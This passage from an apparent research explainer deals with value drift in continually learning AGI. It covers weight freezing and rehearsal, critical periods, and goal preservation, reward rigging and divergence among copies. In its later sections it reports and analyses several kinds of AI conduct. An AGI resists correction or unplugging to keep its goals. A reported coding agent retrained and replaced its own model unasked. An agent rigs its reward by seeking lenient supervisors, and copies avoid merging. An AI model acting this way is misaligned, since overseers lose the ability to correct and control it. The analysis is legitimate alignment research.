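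| What they froze | Harm score after fine-tuning (lower is safer) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 53.84 |
| 10% of the original weights | 33.95 |
| 30% of the original weights | 21.44 |
| 50% of the original weights | 18.43 |
| 10% in the new coordinates | 14.67 |

So safety is easier to isolate than it appears from the original weights, though some harm remained. Kim and colleagues calculate the new coordinates only once, which may not be good enough for a system that learns for years.

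Values might be easier to separate from knowledge in a brain-like AGI. Byrnes expects its beliefs and desires to be in two distinct but connected learned structures, so developers would at least know where to look for its values. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, expects one structure to contain both.

### Selecting and repeating experiences

Developers can also control what a system learns from. For each batch of training examples, Bach and colleagues discarded those with unusually high or low error, calculated how much each remaining example would change the weights, and kept the examples closest to the median. This reduced the average success rate of harmful requests to 10.2% on Qwen2.5-7B and 18.3% on Llama-3.1-8B, lower than with EWC. Selecting examples at random gave 31.1% and 31.9%, so training on less data explains only part of the improvement. Limiting the size of each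 update without discarding any examples barely helped.

Many of the examples that called for large changes were harmless questions with very short answers, which conflicted with the models' tendency to write at length. A language model loses little by skipping these, but an AGI that skipped whatever surprised it most would miss much of what it needed to learn, including evidence that one of its values was mistaken.

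Rehearsal, or replay, mixes old lessons in with new ones. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) compared two ways of doing this while models learned programming, German summarization and science questions in various orders. They added the same 500 rehearsal prompts, some harmful and some harmless, to each task's 5,000 examples. One method trained the model on good answers to these prompts, and the other trained it to match the original model's outputs.

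On Mistral-7B, training on good answers left the success rate of harmful requests 51.1 percentage points below the original model's, but it also increased refusals of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous by 53.4 points. Matching the original model's outputs changed these rates by only 5.4 and 5.1 points, so it mostly preserved the model's existing behaviour. That was undesirable here because the original model had complied with more than half of the harmful requests.

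Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also checked whether the models kept the internal direction that other researchers have linked to refusal. On Mistral, training on good answers turned this direction further from its original position than output matching did, yet the resulting model complied with fewer harmful requests. Developers therefore can't tell whether a value has survived just by checking whether the internal direction linked to it has moved.

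Rehearsal requires data from earlier training, but companies rarely publish the data they used for alignment. *GR-SAP* (2026) proposes having the model generate substitute data by answering a set of prompts. The model must do this before it drifts, because otherwise it would rehearse its drifted answers.

For a brain-like AGI, rehearsal has an advantage over freezing because the system interprets old cases using its current concepts, so the value function can adjust when those concepts change. The mouse experiment offers some support for this. Daily exposure to an odour slowed the change in the neurons' responses, and the change sped up again once the exposure stopped. But rehearsal covers only situations that developers thought to include.

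Guo and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-2-7B after training in medicine, law and programming. Their own method, SafeAnchor, combines projection with a penalty for changing the model's answers to safety-related prompts. It recalculates the protected directions after each subject and rehearses safe answers if performance on a safety test declines by more than 5%.

| Method | Safety score | Score on the new subjects |
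| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| No protection | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Rehearsal | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| Gradient projection | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Guo and colleagues had to adapt the competing methods to a sequence of subjects, so other researchers might get better results with those methods. Still, the combination lost little learning and needed its rehearsal step only 3 times in 15 rounds of training. The test was short, covering three subjects, while an AGI would need the method to work for its whole life.

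### Critical periods

Brains also restrict their own learning. During a critical period, an experience can change a circuit far more than the same experience would later. In 1963, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel reported that after they kept one of a kitten's eyes closed for its first few months, few cells in its visual cortex responded to that eye. Closing an adult cat's eye had no such effect.

A critical period opens when certain inhibitory neurons mature, and it ends as the brain adds molecular brakes on plasticity. One brake is the perineuronal net, a mesh of proteins and sugars that forms around many of these neurons. Another is Lynx1, a protein that weakens the response to acetylcholine, a chemical messenger involved in attention. Removing a brake can restore plasticity. Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues (2002) used an enzyme to dissolve the nets in the visual cortex of adult rats,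 and closing one eye then changed the cortex's responses, as it does during the critical period.

Two experiments in mice are more closely related to values. Repeated safe exposure to a sound that young mice have learned to fear can erase the fear, but in adults the fear tends to return. Nadine Gogolla and colleagues (2009) found that this change coincides with the formation of nets in the amygdala, a region important for fear. When they dissolved the nets in adults, fears that the mice learned afterwards could be erased, as in young mice. Mice can also learn to prefer a place where they have had company, though adults normally learn this poorly. Romain Nardou and colleagues (2023) found that a dose of a psychedelic drug restored this learning in adults, for two days with ketamine and for at least four weeks with ibogaine.

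This suggests that developers could vary plasticity between parts of a system and over time. They might keep the value function highly plastic in the childhood environment, apply a brake before the AGI starts work, and release it for supervised correction. But the best evidence for critical periods concerns the senses, and it is unclear whether human moral values have one. A brake would also preserve the effects of a bad upbringing. Once it was released, the system could learn bad lessons as readily as good ones, so whoever controlled the brake would in effect control the AGI's values.

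### When networks lose the ability to learn

Artificial networks can become rigid without anyone intending it. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained a network to tell two categories of picture apart, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs. Its accuracy on new pairs fell from 89% early in the sequence to 77% by the 2,000th pair, about what a linear model achieves. The network was getting worse at learning new tasks, which is a different problem from catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses what it learned from old ones. Many of its units had stopped responding, and its weights had grown large.

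Dohare and colleagues preserved the ability to learn by continually resetting a small fraction of the least useful units to random values. Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood (2024) addressed forgetting as well, with a method that makes small changes to useful units and larger, partly random ones to the rest. Jacob Springer, Sachin Goyal and colleagues (2025) later found a related problem in language models. A small model trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse after instruction training than a version trained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any change, so the cause may differ from the one in Dohare's networks.

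If an AGI's value function became rigid in this way, developers would lose the ability to correct it, and they would not have chosen when this happened. The remedy of resetting little-used units could also erase a reluctance to help with a coup, because that reluctance might go unused for years. Dohare and colleagues measured accuracy on tasks, which wouldn't reveal this kind of loss.

### Under-sculpting and over-sculpting

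Even if developers had full control over plasticity, they would have to decide when an AGI's values should stop changing. Byrnes describes reward as sculpting an AGI's desires, and thinks both too much and too little sculpting are dangerous.

If the reward function updates the AGI's desires too much, they come to fit it too closely, including its mistakes. For example, if people's positive feedback is part of the reward, the AGI could learn that it can get more of this feedback by forcing people to give it, such as by kidnapping their families. Continued learning pushes the AGI towards such exploits because they earn more reward.

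If an AGI's values change too little as its knowledge grows, it has to apply half-formed values to situations they never covered. Suppose it wants people to flourish and could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. Doing so would fit some of what people mean by flourishing and conflict with the rest. A person would keep thinking about the case and consulting their own moral reactions. An AGI without humanlike social drives might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its confused concept of flourishing with new concepts that it had never learned to care about.

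Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because "flourishing" partly means "good", so they judge what counts as flourishing using their whole moral sense, which the AGI would lack. A commenter on his post was less worried, because models such as Claude Opus already use moral intuitions from training to reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar cases. Byrnes had already partly answered this by noting that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so cases that seem strange may be familiar to a language model. The commenter also thought that people learn much of their morality from culture, through their world models.

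Byrnes thinks that letting reward shape the AGI's values for a while and then stopping is too crude a compromise. It assumes that the AGI learns the intended value before it learns the exploits. But the AGI may learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because it learns from the annoyance that follows getting caught. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong value.

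He finds selective pauses more promising, and suspects that human compassion depends on them. In his account, inborn circuits detect when another person is present, and the brain updates its sense of compassion only then. When people are absent, the brain still applies what it has learned, so most people don't gradually learn to betray friends who aren't there to object. In the sales example, developers could let teachers' reactions, but not customers', change how much the AI values honesty. The AI would then need a reliable way to tell the two apart.

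Pauses can preserve errors too. Someone with a phobia of spiders may see thousands of harmless ones without becoming less afraid, because the thought of a spider triggers fear, which the brain treats as evidence that spiders are dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this a trapped prior. Correcting it can take carefully designed exposure therapy.

Byrnes has no solution to the dilemma, and researchers disagree about how bad the failures would be. Many expect an over-sculpted AGI to fail catastrophically. Some expect an under-sculpted one to lead to human extinction, while others expect a gradual decline, or a good future that falls short of what was possible. Byrnes leans towards expecting the more blatant failures but admits he has no crisp argument for this.

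### Locking in mistakes

A method that kept an AGI's values steady would also preserve the mistaken ones. The commenter on Byrnes's post observed that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even people who saw slaves suffer every day. If developers in such a society had built an AGI with their own values permanently fixed in it, it would have gone on accepting slavery after people had stopped. Today's developers presumably also hold some mistaken values without knowing which ones.

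The experiments on fine-tuning don't measure this drawback. A method counts as successful if the model keeps refusing harmful requests or otherwise behaves as its developers first intended. A method that preserved a mistake in those intentions would score just as well.

Standards of good behaviour also change for ordinary reasons, such as new laws and newly discovered failures. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning in language models, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish between forgetting an old norm and having an old norm conflict with a new one. They find that most current methods address only forgetting. They suggest keeping safety rules in frozen layers and other preferences in small modules that developers can update. Someone would still have to decide which norms to freeze, and the concepts those norms refer to would keep changing.

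Locking an AGI's values in a way that developers can undo would have fewer drawbacks than locking them permanently. But developers would need to be able to undo the lock even if the AGI didn't want them to, and it might not, since an AGI with goals for the future has a reason to keep those goals as they are.

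## Agents that choose the experiences that will change them

An AGI could protect its goals without editing its own code, because it would choose many of its experiences. Like a person, it would decide what to read, whom to talk to and what to try. Each experience would adjust its values, and its next choice would depend on the adjusted values.

Suppose an AI can spend its time either checking results or writing persuasive articles. It values checking at 0.5, and checking reliably gives a reward of 0.5. It values persuasion at 0.3, but persuasion would give a reward of 0.6. If it always picks what it values more, it will keep checking results and never find out that persuasion gives a higher reward. But if a manager assigns it eleven articles and its learning rate is 0.1, the value it places on persuasion rises to 0.51, and it then chooses persuasion on its own.

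Without the manager, this AI would have kept its old values by accident, but a system that understood itself better could keep them on purpose. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes, though he might well enjoy them, because he doesn't want to get addicted. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". The agent avoids situations that its reward function would score highly because it doesn't want the new desires that would follow. To do this, it has to know how it learns and plan ahead.

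An AGI might also hack into itself and lower its learning rates, which people can't do because brain surgery is much harder than editing code. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes experiments in which a coding agent on a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model that powered it, though nobody had told it to train anything.

An agent's choices also affect what it believes. Herd, Read and colleagues point out in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* that an agent could direct its own learning and attention so that its goals seem fulfilled when they are not. For example, an agent that values fluffy bunnies might simulate them because that is easier than looking after real ones.

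### Present values and later values

A teacher might consider leaving her school for a job in finance. She cares about her pupils and not much about money, but she expects that a few years among bankers would change her priorities.

| Option | Worth by her present values | Worth by the values she would have later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay | 10 | 10 |
| Leave | 4 | 15 |

She should stay if she goes by her present values, since 10 is more than 4, but leave if she goes by her later values, since 15 is more than 10. More information about either job won't resolve this conflict, because both answers are already based on the same facts.

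Judging an experience by present values and judging it by later values both have unwelcome consequences. Herd and colleagues imagine an implant that makes every moment feel blissful and profound, and switches off just long enough for its owner to eat and stay healthy. Someone who judges by present goals would refuse it, because they would stop caring about those goals and never achieve them. Someone who wants the most total future reward would accept it. Judging by later values therefore favours whichever values are easiest to satisfy. But judging only by present values would rule out much of growing up, because a ten-year-old who did so strictly would try to keep a ten-year-old's interests.

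### Transformative experience and aspiration

The philosopher L. A. Paul made this kind of choice a major topic in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. She writes that an experience can transform someone by teaching them what something is like when they could not have learned it otherwise, or by changing their core preferences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives her example of the first kind, tasting durian, a fruit that some people love and others compare to dead rats. Hearing this doesn't tell you how it will taste to you. Becoming a parent, Paul's main example, usually transforms a person in both ways.

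Standard decision theory multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Paul argues that someone who has never had a child can't assign those values, because they depend on what being a parent is like. Even if she could, her preferences might change once the child arrived. Paul would therefore question the teacher's basis for the number 15.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* surveys the replies. Elizabeth Harman argues that people can learn a good deal about parenthood beforehand, for instance by caring for a much younger sibling. Paul answers that someone with enough experience of that kind has already been transformed. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't describe. It still seems rational to look. Paul accepts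 that people can choose this way, but thinks the choice would not be authentic, because they would be valuing the experience based on other people's reports and not on their own idea of their future.

She suggests that people ask whether they want to discover who they would become. But curiosity about oneself is an odd reason to have a child. Agnes Callard adds that wanting to make this discovery does not help people choose between two options that would both be transformative.

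Richard Pettigrew concentrates on the change in preferences. In his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he proposes that people combine the values of their past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. If the teacher gives her later values a weight of *w* and her present values the rest, leaving is worth

4(1 − *w*) + 15*w* = 4 + 11*w*

Staying is worth 10 either way, so she should leave if *w* is above 6/11, or about 0.55. If there is a 30% chance that finance would not change her values, the expected later value of leaving falls to 11.7, and she should leave only if *w* is above about 0.78.

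Paul objects that this adds up the interests of a person's future selves as if they were other people, when the difficulty is that the future person is supposed to be oneself. The calculation also assumes that the two selves measure value on the same scale. If the later self used numbers twice as big for everything, her 10 and 15 would be worth 5 and 7.5 on the present scale. If it were certain how she would change, the teacher should then leave only if *w* is above about 0.71, instead of 0.55. Pettigrew proposes a way to match the scales, but whether it works is an open question.

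In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard argues that people work their way into new values rather than leaping from one set to another. A beginner at wine tasting can't yet appreciate a good wine, but has a vague sense that there is something to appreciate. Callard calls the beginner's reasons "proleptic", meaning that they are provisional and point towards a value the person doesn't yet fully grasp. Similarly, a decision to have a child often comes in the middle of a long process of thinking and preparing. If the teacher were an aspirant, she would suspect that her present 4 was a mistake and try to learn better. Callard's account convincingly explains how someone can rationally seek new values. It doesn't guarantee that those values are good, since a recruit to a violent movement may also feel that he is starting to understand something important.

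Other philosophers doubt that ordinary rational choice can settle these decisions. Ruth Chang thinks that when a person's existing reasons don't settle a choice, committing to an option can create or strengthen a reason for it. Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought people could at least be reasonable, by taking big decisions in small, reversible steps. For example, a couple might live together before they marry.

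### Binding a future self

A series of small changes can also lead people to a result they never intended. In *The Legend of Murder-Gandhi*, Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses, because he doesn't want anyone to die. He is then offered a million dollars to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by only 1%. He accepts, because he could do a lot of good with the money and would still be very peaceful. But now that he is slightly less reluctant, he has even less reason to refuse the next pill. If each pill removes 1% of the reluctance that remains, a hundred pills leave about 37% of his original reluctance. Gandhi would do better to fix a stopping point in advance and arrange a penalty for passing it.

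Derek Parfit's best-known example of precommitment is a young Russian nobleman who will one day inherit large estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that wealth and age will change his mind. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists.

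If he does change his mind, his wife has to choose between keeping the promise she made to him when he was young and doing what he wants now. Families face a similar choice when a relative with dementia seems content with a life that he or she once left written instructions not to prolong. If a person has changed deeply enough, holding them to their earlier wishes starts to resemble holding them to someone else's.

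An AGI could bind its future self in similar ways. It might ask its developers to lower its learning rate, give up access to tempting tools, or leave instructions with another AI. It could also make arrangements that its developers didn't know about and couldn't reverse.

### Why agents tend to preserve their goals

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that almost any sufficiently powerful AI will try to keep its goals. His argument uses a utility function, which scores each outcome by how desirable it is. An agent that loves books will not want to become one that burns them, because fewer books would then survive, and it judges that outcome by its current love of books. The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal.

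Omohundro lists three exceptions. An agent's utility function could refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for having a different one. Storing the function could take so many resources that the agent deletes parts it expects never to use. Or the agent could acquire a desire for revenge and show it to rivals to deter them, a case he credits to Carl Shulman.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) tested the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They considered agents that can rewrite their own utility function or policy, the rule they use to choose actions. Whether such an agent keeps its goals depends on how it evaluates the future.

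| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Does it foresee how a change to itself will alter its later actions? | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | Gives itself a goal that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | May change itself for no reason, and do damage |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | Makes only harmless changes |

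Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a command, it can replace its utility function with one that returns 1, the maximum, whatever happens. If the agent discounts each later step by a factor γ, the total is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 this comes to 10, and no plan can score higher, so a hedonistic agent types the command. A realistic agent foresees that its later self would stop trying to win at chess, which is bad by its present standard, so it does not change the function. In the teacher's position, the hedonistic agent would take the finance job and the realistic agent would stay.

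The proof about realistic agents assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating, such as tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins. Everitt and colleagues don't count ordinary learning as self-modification, so the proof doesn't cover values that change through experience, as a brain-like AGI's would. The reasoning should still apply to any learning the system can foresee.

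Byrnes expects this of a brain-like AGI because it would evaluate every plan, including plans to change itself, with its current value function. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), he imagines a supervillain threatening to blow up the moon. Someone who loves the moon would not protect it by making themselves believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to their ceiling.

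### Rigging a learned reward

Having the agent learn its reward function from people may not avoid the problem, because an agent that is also trying to maximize that function can have a reason to influence what people teach it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue, where the parent's answer determines the child's reward function. The child would get a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function but only 1 under the doctor's, because banking is easier to succeed at.

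They call a learning process unriggable if the agent's behaviour can't change, on average, which reward function it will end up with. Formally, let *h* be a complete history of what the agent does and observes, and let π be its policy. Let *R̄*(*h*) be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by how likely the process is to select each one after *h*. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards,

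Σₕ *P*(*h* | π) *R̄*(*h*) is the same for every policy π

Otherwise it is riggable. In the career example, the result depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Can the child rig it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother certainly "banker", father certainly "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Yes |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | No |
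| Both certain to agree, equally likely on either | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | No |

In the first row, the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is better than the 1 that comes from asking the father. But the penalty makes asking her worse for both a banker and a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that when the learning process is unriggable, the best policy never accepts a loss that is certain under every reward function the agent might learn. For every riggable process, some consistent relabelling of the reward functions makes the best policy accept such a loss.

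A riggable process can also lead an agent to avoid learning. In one of their simulations, the agent could ask its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Both would say "doctor", but if it asked neither, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right. It could walk to a stethoscope or to some money, which was worth 10 to a banker and nothing to a doctor. It learned to go straight to the money without asking. By its own calculation it earned 4.9, which is half of 10 minus 0.1 for the step. By the doctor's reward function, which was the correct one, it earned −0.1.

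Unriggable processes can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can press a button that swaps the rewards, so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. Pressing the button leaves each reward function equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent presses the button.

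A stronger condition rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but can't change. The third row of the table meets this condition, because the parents agree and asking either one only reveals their answer. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also show how to construct, for any unriggable process, an uninfluenceable one with the same average result, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough.

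Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Developers could tell the agent to maximize the reward they would have written down in an hour's time if they had never switched it on. The agent could still write a note of its own, but it would learn nothing from that note about what they would have written. To use this method, developers would need to define their terms precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable. This is a serious difficulty for a system that learns for life, because its developers would want to keep correcting it. An AGI might, for example, rig the process by taking its ethical questions to the most lenient supervisor.

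### Guarding good values and bad ones

Whether developers should want an AGI to guard its values depends on what those values are. Byrnes notes that some alignment researchers hope an AGI would protect good values from corruption, while others fear it would protect bad ones. For example, an honest AI could turn down a sales job that it expected to make it less honest, but a dishonest AI could also avoid situations that would train it to be more honest.

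An AGI's values might still be wrong when it first becomes able to guard them. Everitt and colleagues point out that if their realistic agent starts with the wrong utility function, it will resist its designers' attempts to correct that function. If its designers meant it to learn its utility function over time, it will want to turn itself into an agent that has stopped learning. Omohundro expects even a chess robot to resist being unplugged, since it can't play chess while off.

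The two kinds of guarding can also be hard to tell apart from outside. An AI that declines a task because the work might corrupt it could be protecting either its honesty or a hidden ambition. If developers can't check which one it is protecting, the safer choice is probably a system that lets them decide whether it does the task. Such a system would drift more easily, and whoever controlled its training could misuse it, but its developers could still correct their mistakes.

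Byrnes considers resistance to value change a very strong default for an AGI with desires about the distant future, though not an inevitable one. For example, someone leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is. Yet people often welcome slower changes and call them growing wiser, perhaps partly because they have no choice. An AGI might also have other desires, such as a wish to accept correction, that outweigh its wish to stay the same. It is unclear whether those other desires would last. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes how desires about future outcomes could gradually crowd out desires to be honest or helpful.

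### Curiosity and short-sightedness

Curiosity could make an agent accept a change it would otherwise refuse. Under the teacher's present values, leaving is worth 6 less than staying. If she already values new experiences enough to add more than 6 to the value of leaving, she will leave, even though she gives her later values no weight. Herd and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why people are vulnerable to drugs. They have learned from past pleasures that new sources of pleasure are worth having, so their present values already favour the next one.

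For this to work, the agent has to value novelty for its own sake. Developers can also make an agent explore by adding a rule that it occasionally acts at random. But Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may remove the rule, because random actions usually serve its current goals less well. Curiosity isn't reliably good for safety either. Byrnes thinks a curiosity drive makes misalignment worse, and a curious AGI might be as willing to try a corrupting experience as a corrective one.

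Short-sightedness is a simpler reason an agent would guard its values less. Suppose a drug gives a person pleasure worth 1 today and, a year later, changes their wants in a way that does harm of 10, judged by their present values. Someone who discounts the future by 5% a month counts that harm as 5.4 and refuses the drug, while someone who discounts it by 20% a month counts the harm as 0.69 and takes it.

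An agent can also be short-sighted because it isn't planning at all. Herd and colleagues explain that people predict the consequences of only some decisions. For the rest, they rely on learned estimates of what has worked well before, which takes far less computation. An AGI might need the same shortcut. Herd and colleagues suggest a hybrid that predicts the consequences of important actions, such as editing its own motivations, but uses quick estimates to decide what to think about.

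Such a hybrid might resist deliberate correction while its everyday experiences still changed its values. It would examine a proposed retraining carefully, because its developers would have announced it and the effects on its goals would be obvious. But it might choose which customer to speak to next or which article to read without considering the effect on its values, although thousands of those choices could change them more than the retraining would.

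## Copies of one system that learn separately

A developer that had raised one competent brain-like AGI could spread the cost of its upbringing over many copies. Byrnes imagines spending decades raising a child into a highly trained adult, then using a duplicating machine to send 1,000 copies to 1,000 different jobs. If the upbringing cost $40 million, Byrnes's figure for training GPT-4, that would be $40,000 per copy.

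The copies would be identical only at the moment of copying. Stephanie Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* describes two possible futures. In one, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which learns about the business and updates every minute. In the other, half the world's adults each have an assistant that keeps learning about their lives. That would mean nearly three billion systems, each with its own history.

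### How fast copies move apart

Consider a single number, such as the value each copy places on honesty. Suppose every update moves it up or down at random by a typical amount σ. The moves partly cancel, so after *n* updates the variance of one copy's value is *n*σ². The variances of two independent copies add up, which makes the typical gap between them

√(*n*σ² + *n*σ²) = σ√(2*n*)

With σ = 0.001, the gap is about 0.14 after 10,000 updates, and it takes 40,000 updates to double.

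Real jobs would also push the copies' values in consistent directions. If a sales job lowers the value one copy places on honesty by 0.0001 per update and a teaching job leaves another copy's unchanged, this part of the gap between them grows in proportion to *n*. It overtakes the random part after 200 updates and reaches 1 after 10,000. Feedback can widen the gap even faster. A copy that likes persuasion slightly more than the others may choose more persuasive work, which makes it like persuasion more. If each update widens an existing gap by 0.1%, the gap is 2.7 times as large after 1,000 updates and 148 times as large after 5,000.

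A shared reward function could keep the copies' values close. If each update also moves every copy 1% of the way back towards the same value, the random gap levels off at about σ/√0.01, or 0.01, however long the copies run. This works only if the reward function favours the same value in every job, which it did not in the earlier sales example.

### One failure or a thousand

Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of going badly wrong. If the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one of 1,000 does so is

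1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Independence is a strong assumption because all the copies had the same childhood and would share any flaw it left. They might also read the same news or receive the same faulty update. The table shows what happens if some or all of the risk comes from a common cause that makes every copy fail at once.

| Source of the 0.1% risk | Chance that at least one copy fails | Chance that all 1,000 fail | Average number of failures |
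| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each copy's own experience | 63% | Practically zero | 1 |
| Half own experience, half common cause | 39% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Common cause only | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |

The average is the same in every row, so shared causes don't make failure more common overall, but they replace frequent failures of a few copies with rare failures of all the copies at once.

### Identical mice and cloned fish

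Animal experiments give some idea of how far identical individuals diverge. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints a 2013 study by Julia Freund and colleagues, who put 40 young, inbred, genetically almost identical female mice into one large enclosure for three months. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas recorded where it went. The researchers scored how evenly each mouse spread its time across the enclosure and added up its scores over four periods. The variance in these running totals among the mice grew 22-fold between the first period and the last.

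That figure overstates the divergence. If every mouse had kept its original habits, the differences between the cumulative totals would still have quadrupled over four periods, and the variance would have grown 16-fold. A mouse's early roaming did not significantly predict how fast its total rose afterwards, which is better evidence of divergence, though a study of 40 mice could miss a moderate link. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* reports that differences also grew in a similar experiment with 38 mice, which measured roaming in separate three-week blocks.

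The animals' brains also differed. In Freund's study, mice that roamed more widely had more new neurons in the hippocampus (a correlation of 0.46), but this doesn't establish which caused which. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* (Körholz, Zocher and colleagues, 2018) compared 40 identical mice in a rich environment with 40 in standard cages. The rich environment made the mice vary more in some traits but not in others.

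Mice that live together might become different because they take on different social roles. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, tested the effect of social contact in the Amazon molly, an all-female species whose offspring are clones. They raised 94 fish in standardized tanks. Some lived alone from birth, and others first spent 7 or 28 days with their siblings. At seven weeks, they measured on four occasions how far each fish swam in five minutes. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variation in distance, even among fish that had always lived alone, and social contact had no clear effect.

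Bierbach and colleagues suggest that tiny differences, perhaps in the smells that reached each fish, could have started feedback loops. A later paper, *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, concludes that individuals already differ at birth. *Born This Way*, also later, followed 107 of these fish through their first 28 days and likewise traces part of their individuality to before birth.

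Software copies would start exactly alike, so in identical surroundings they might diverge less than the fish did. But 1,000 jobs would differ from one another far more than the 94 fish tanks did. Roaming and swimming are also habits rather than values, and studies of human twins are better evidence about values.

### Averaging the copies' weights

Developers might want to recombine the copies to pool what they had learned and have one system again. The simplest way is to average their weights. If values drifted as in the random model and averaging weights also averaged values, combining *k* copies would shrink the typical drift from σ√*n* to σ√(*n*/*k*). With 1,000 copies, the drift would be about 32 times smaller. Averaging would not reduce a push that affected every copy equally.

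Averaging works only if each weight does much the same job in every copy. For example, a network could tell cats from dogs by subtracting the activity of its dog unit from that of its cat unit. Two such networks can both work even if unit 1 detects cats and unit 2 detects dogs in one, while the units are the other way round in the other. In their average, each unit responds equally to cats and dogs, and the two subtractions cancel out, so the output is always zero.

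*Model soups* (2022) describes an experiment in which two image networks began with the same random weights but saw their training pictures in a different order. Averaging their weights produced a network that did no better than chance. Networks that had shared part of their training could be averaged without losing accuracy. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), averaging separately pretrained language models also gave nearly random performance, so the researchers used distillation instead, training a new model on the outputs of the old ones. Copies of one adult AGI would have the shared training that averaging requires, but their weights might soon differ too much to be averaged.

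In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) trained eight copies of an image model on different tasks. Between 256 and 2,048 training steps, the copies' average accuracy on their own tasks rose from 88.4% to 90.0%, but the accuracy of the merged model fell by about 3 percentage points under three common merging methods. The researchers found that late in training the copies mostly memorize a few difficult examples, which are lost in merging. Merging copies of an AGI might likewise lose what each copy found hardest to learn.

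Plain averaging did poorly overall in that experiment but, unlike the other methods, didn't get worse with longer training. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026), it lost 14 to 23 points when language models were trained for five times as long as was best for each model alone. A method called TIES, which discards small changes and resolves conflicts over direction before averaging, worked best after such overtraining. So the right method seems to depend on the models and the training. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), plain averaging also gets worse with many models and very different tasks. A system with 1,000 copies in 1,000 jobs would have both problems.

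Kozodoi and colleagues merged five models, one of which had learned to refuse harmful requests. At the largest size they tested, the plain average refused at most 25.5% of such requests, while the best TIES merge refused 68.5%. Averaging can therefore dilute good behavior that one copy has learned, as well as bad.

### Pooling experience instead

Another option is to collect the copies' experiences, train one system on all of them, and replace every copy with the result. Cursor does something like this with Composer. This approach avoids mismatched weights, but the central system has to learn everything again, and customers may not want to hand over their records. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) surveys ways for agents to improve together without moving their private data. But if agents share only their updates, those learned in different environments can conflict. *Fed-SE* (2025) reduces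 the conflict by filtering each agent's experiences before the agent learns from them.

Copies could also share written lessons. *FedAgentKE* (2026) turns agents' experiences into short pieces of shared knowledge, and performance improved as more agents joined, even though they were built differently. This approach suits copies that have diverged too far to average. But if Byrnes is right about the limits of written explanations, each copy would have to study a difficult lesson before understanding it.

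A copy that wanted to keep its present values might try to avoid merging with copies that had different ones.

### How one copy's values could spread

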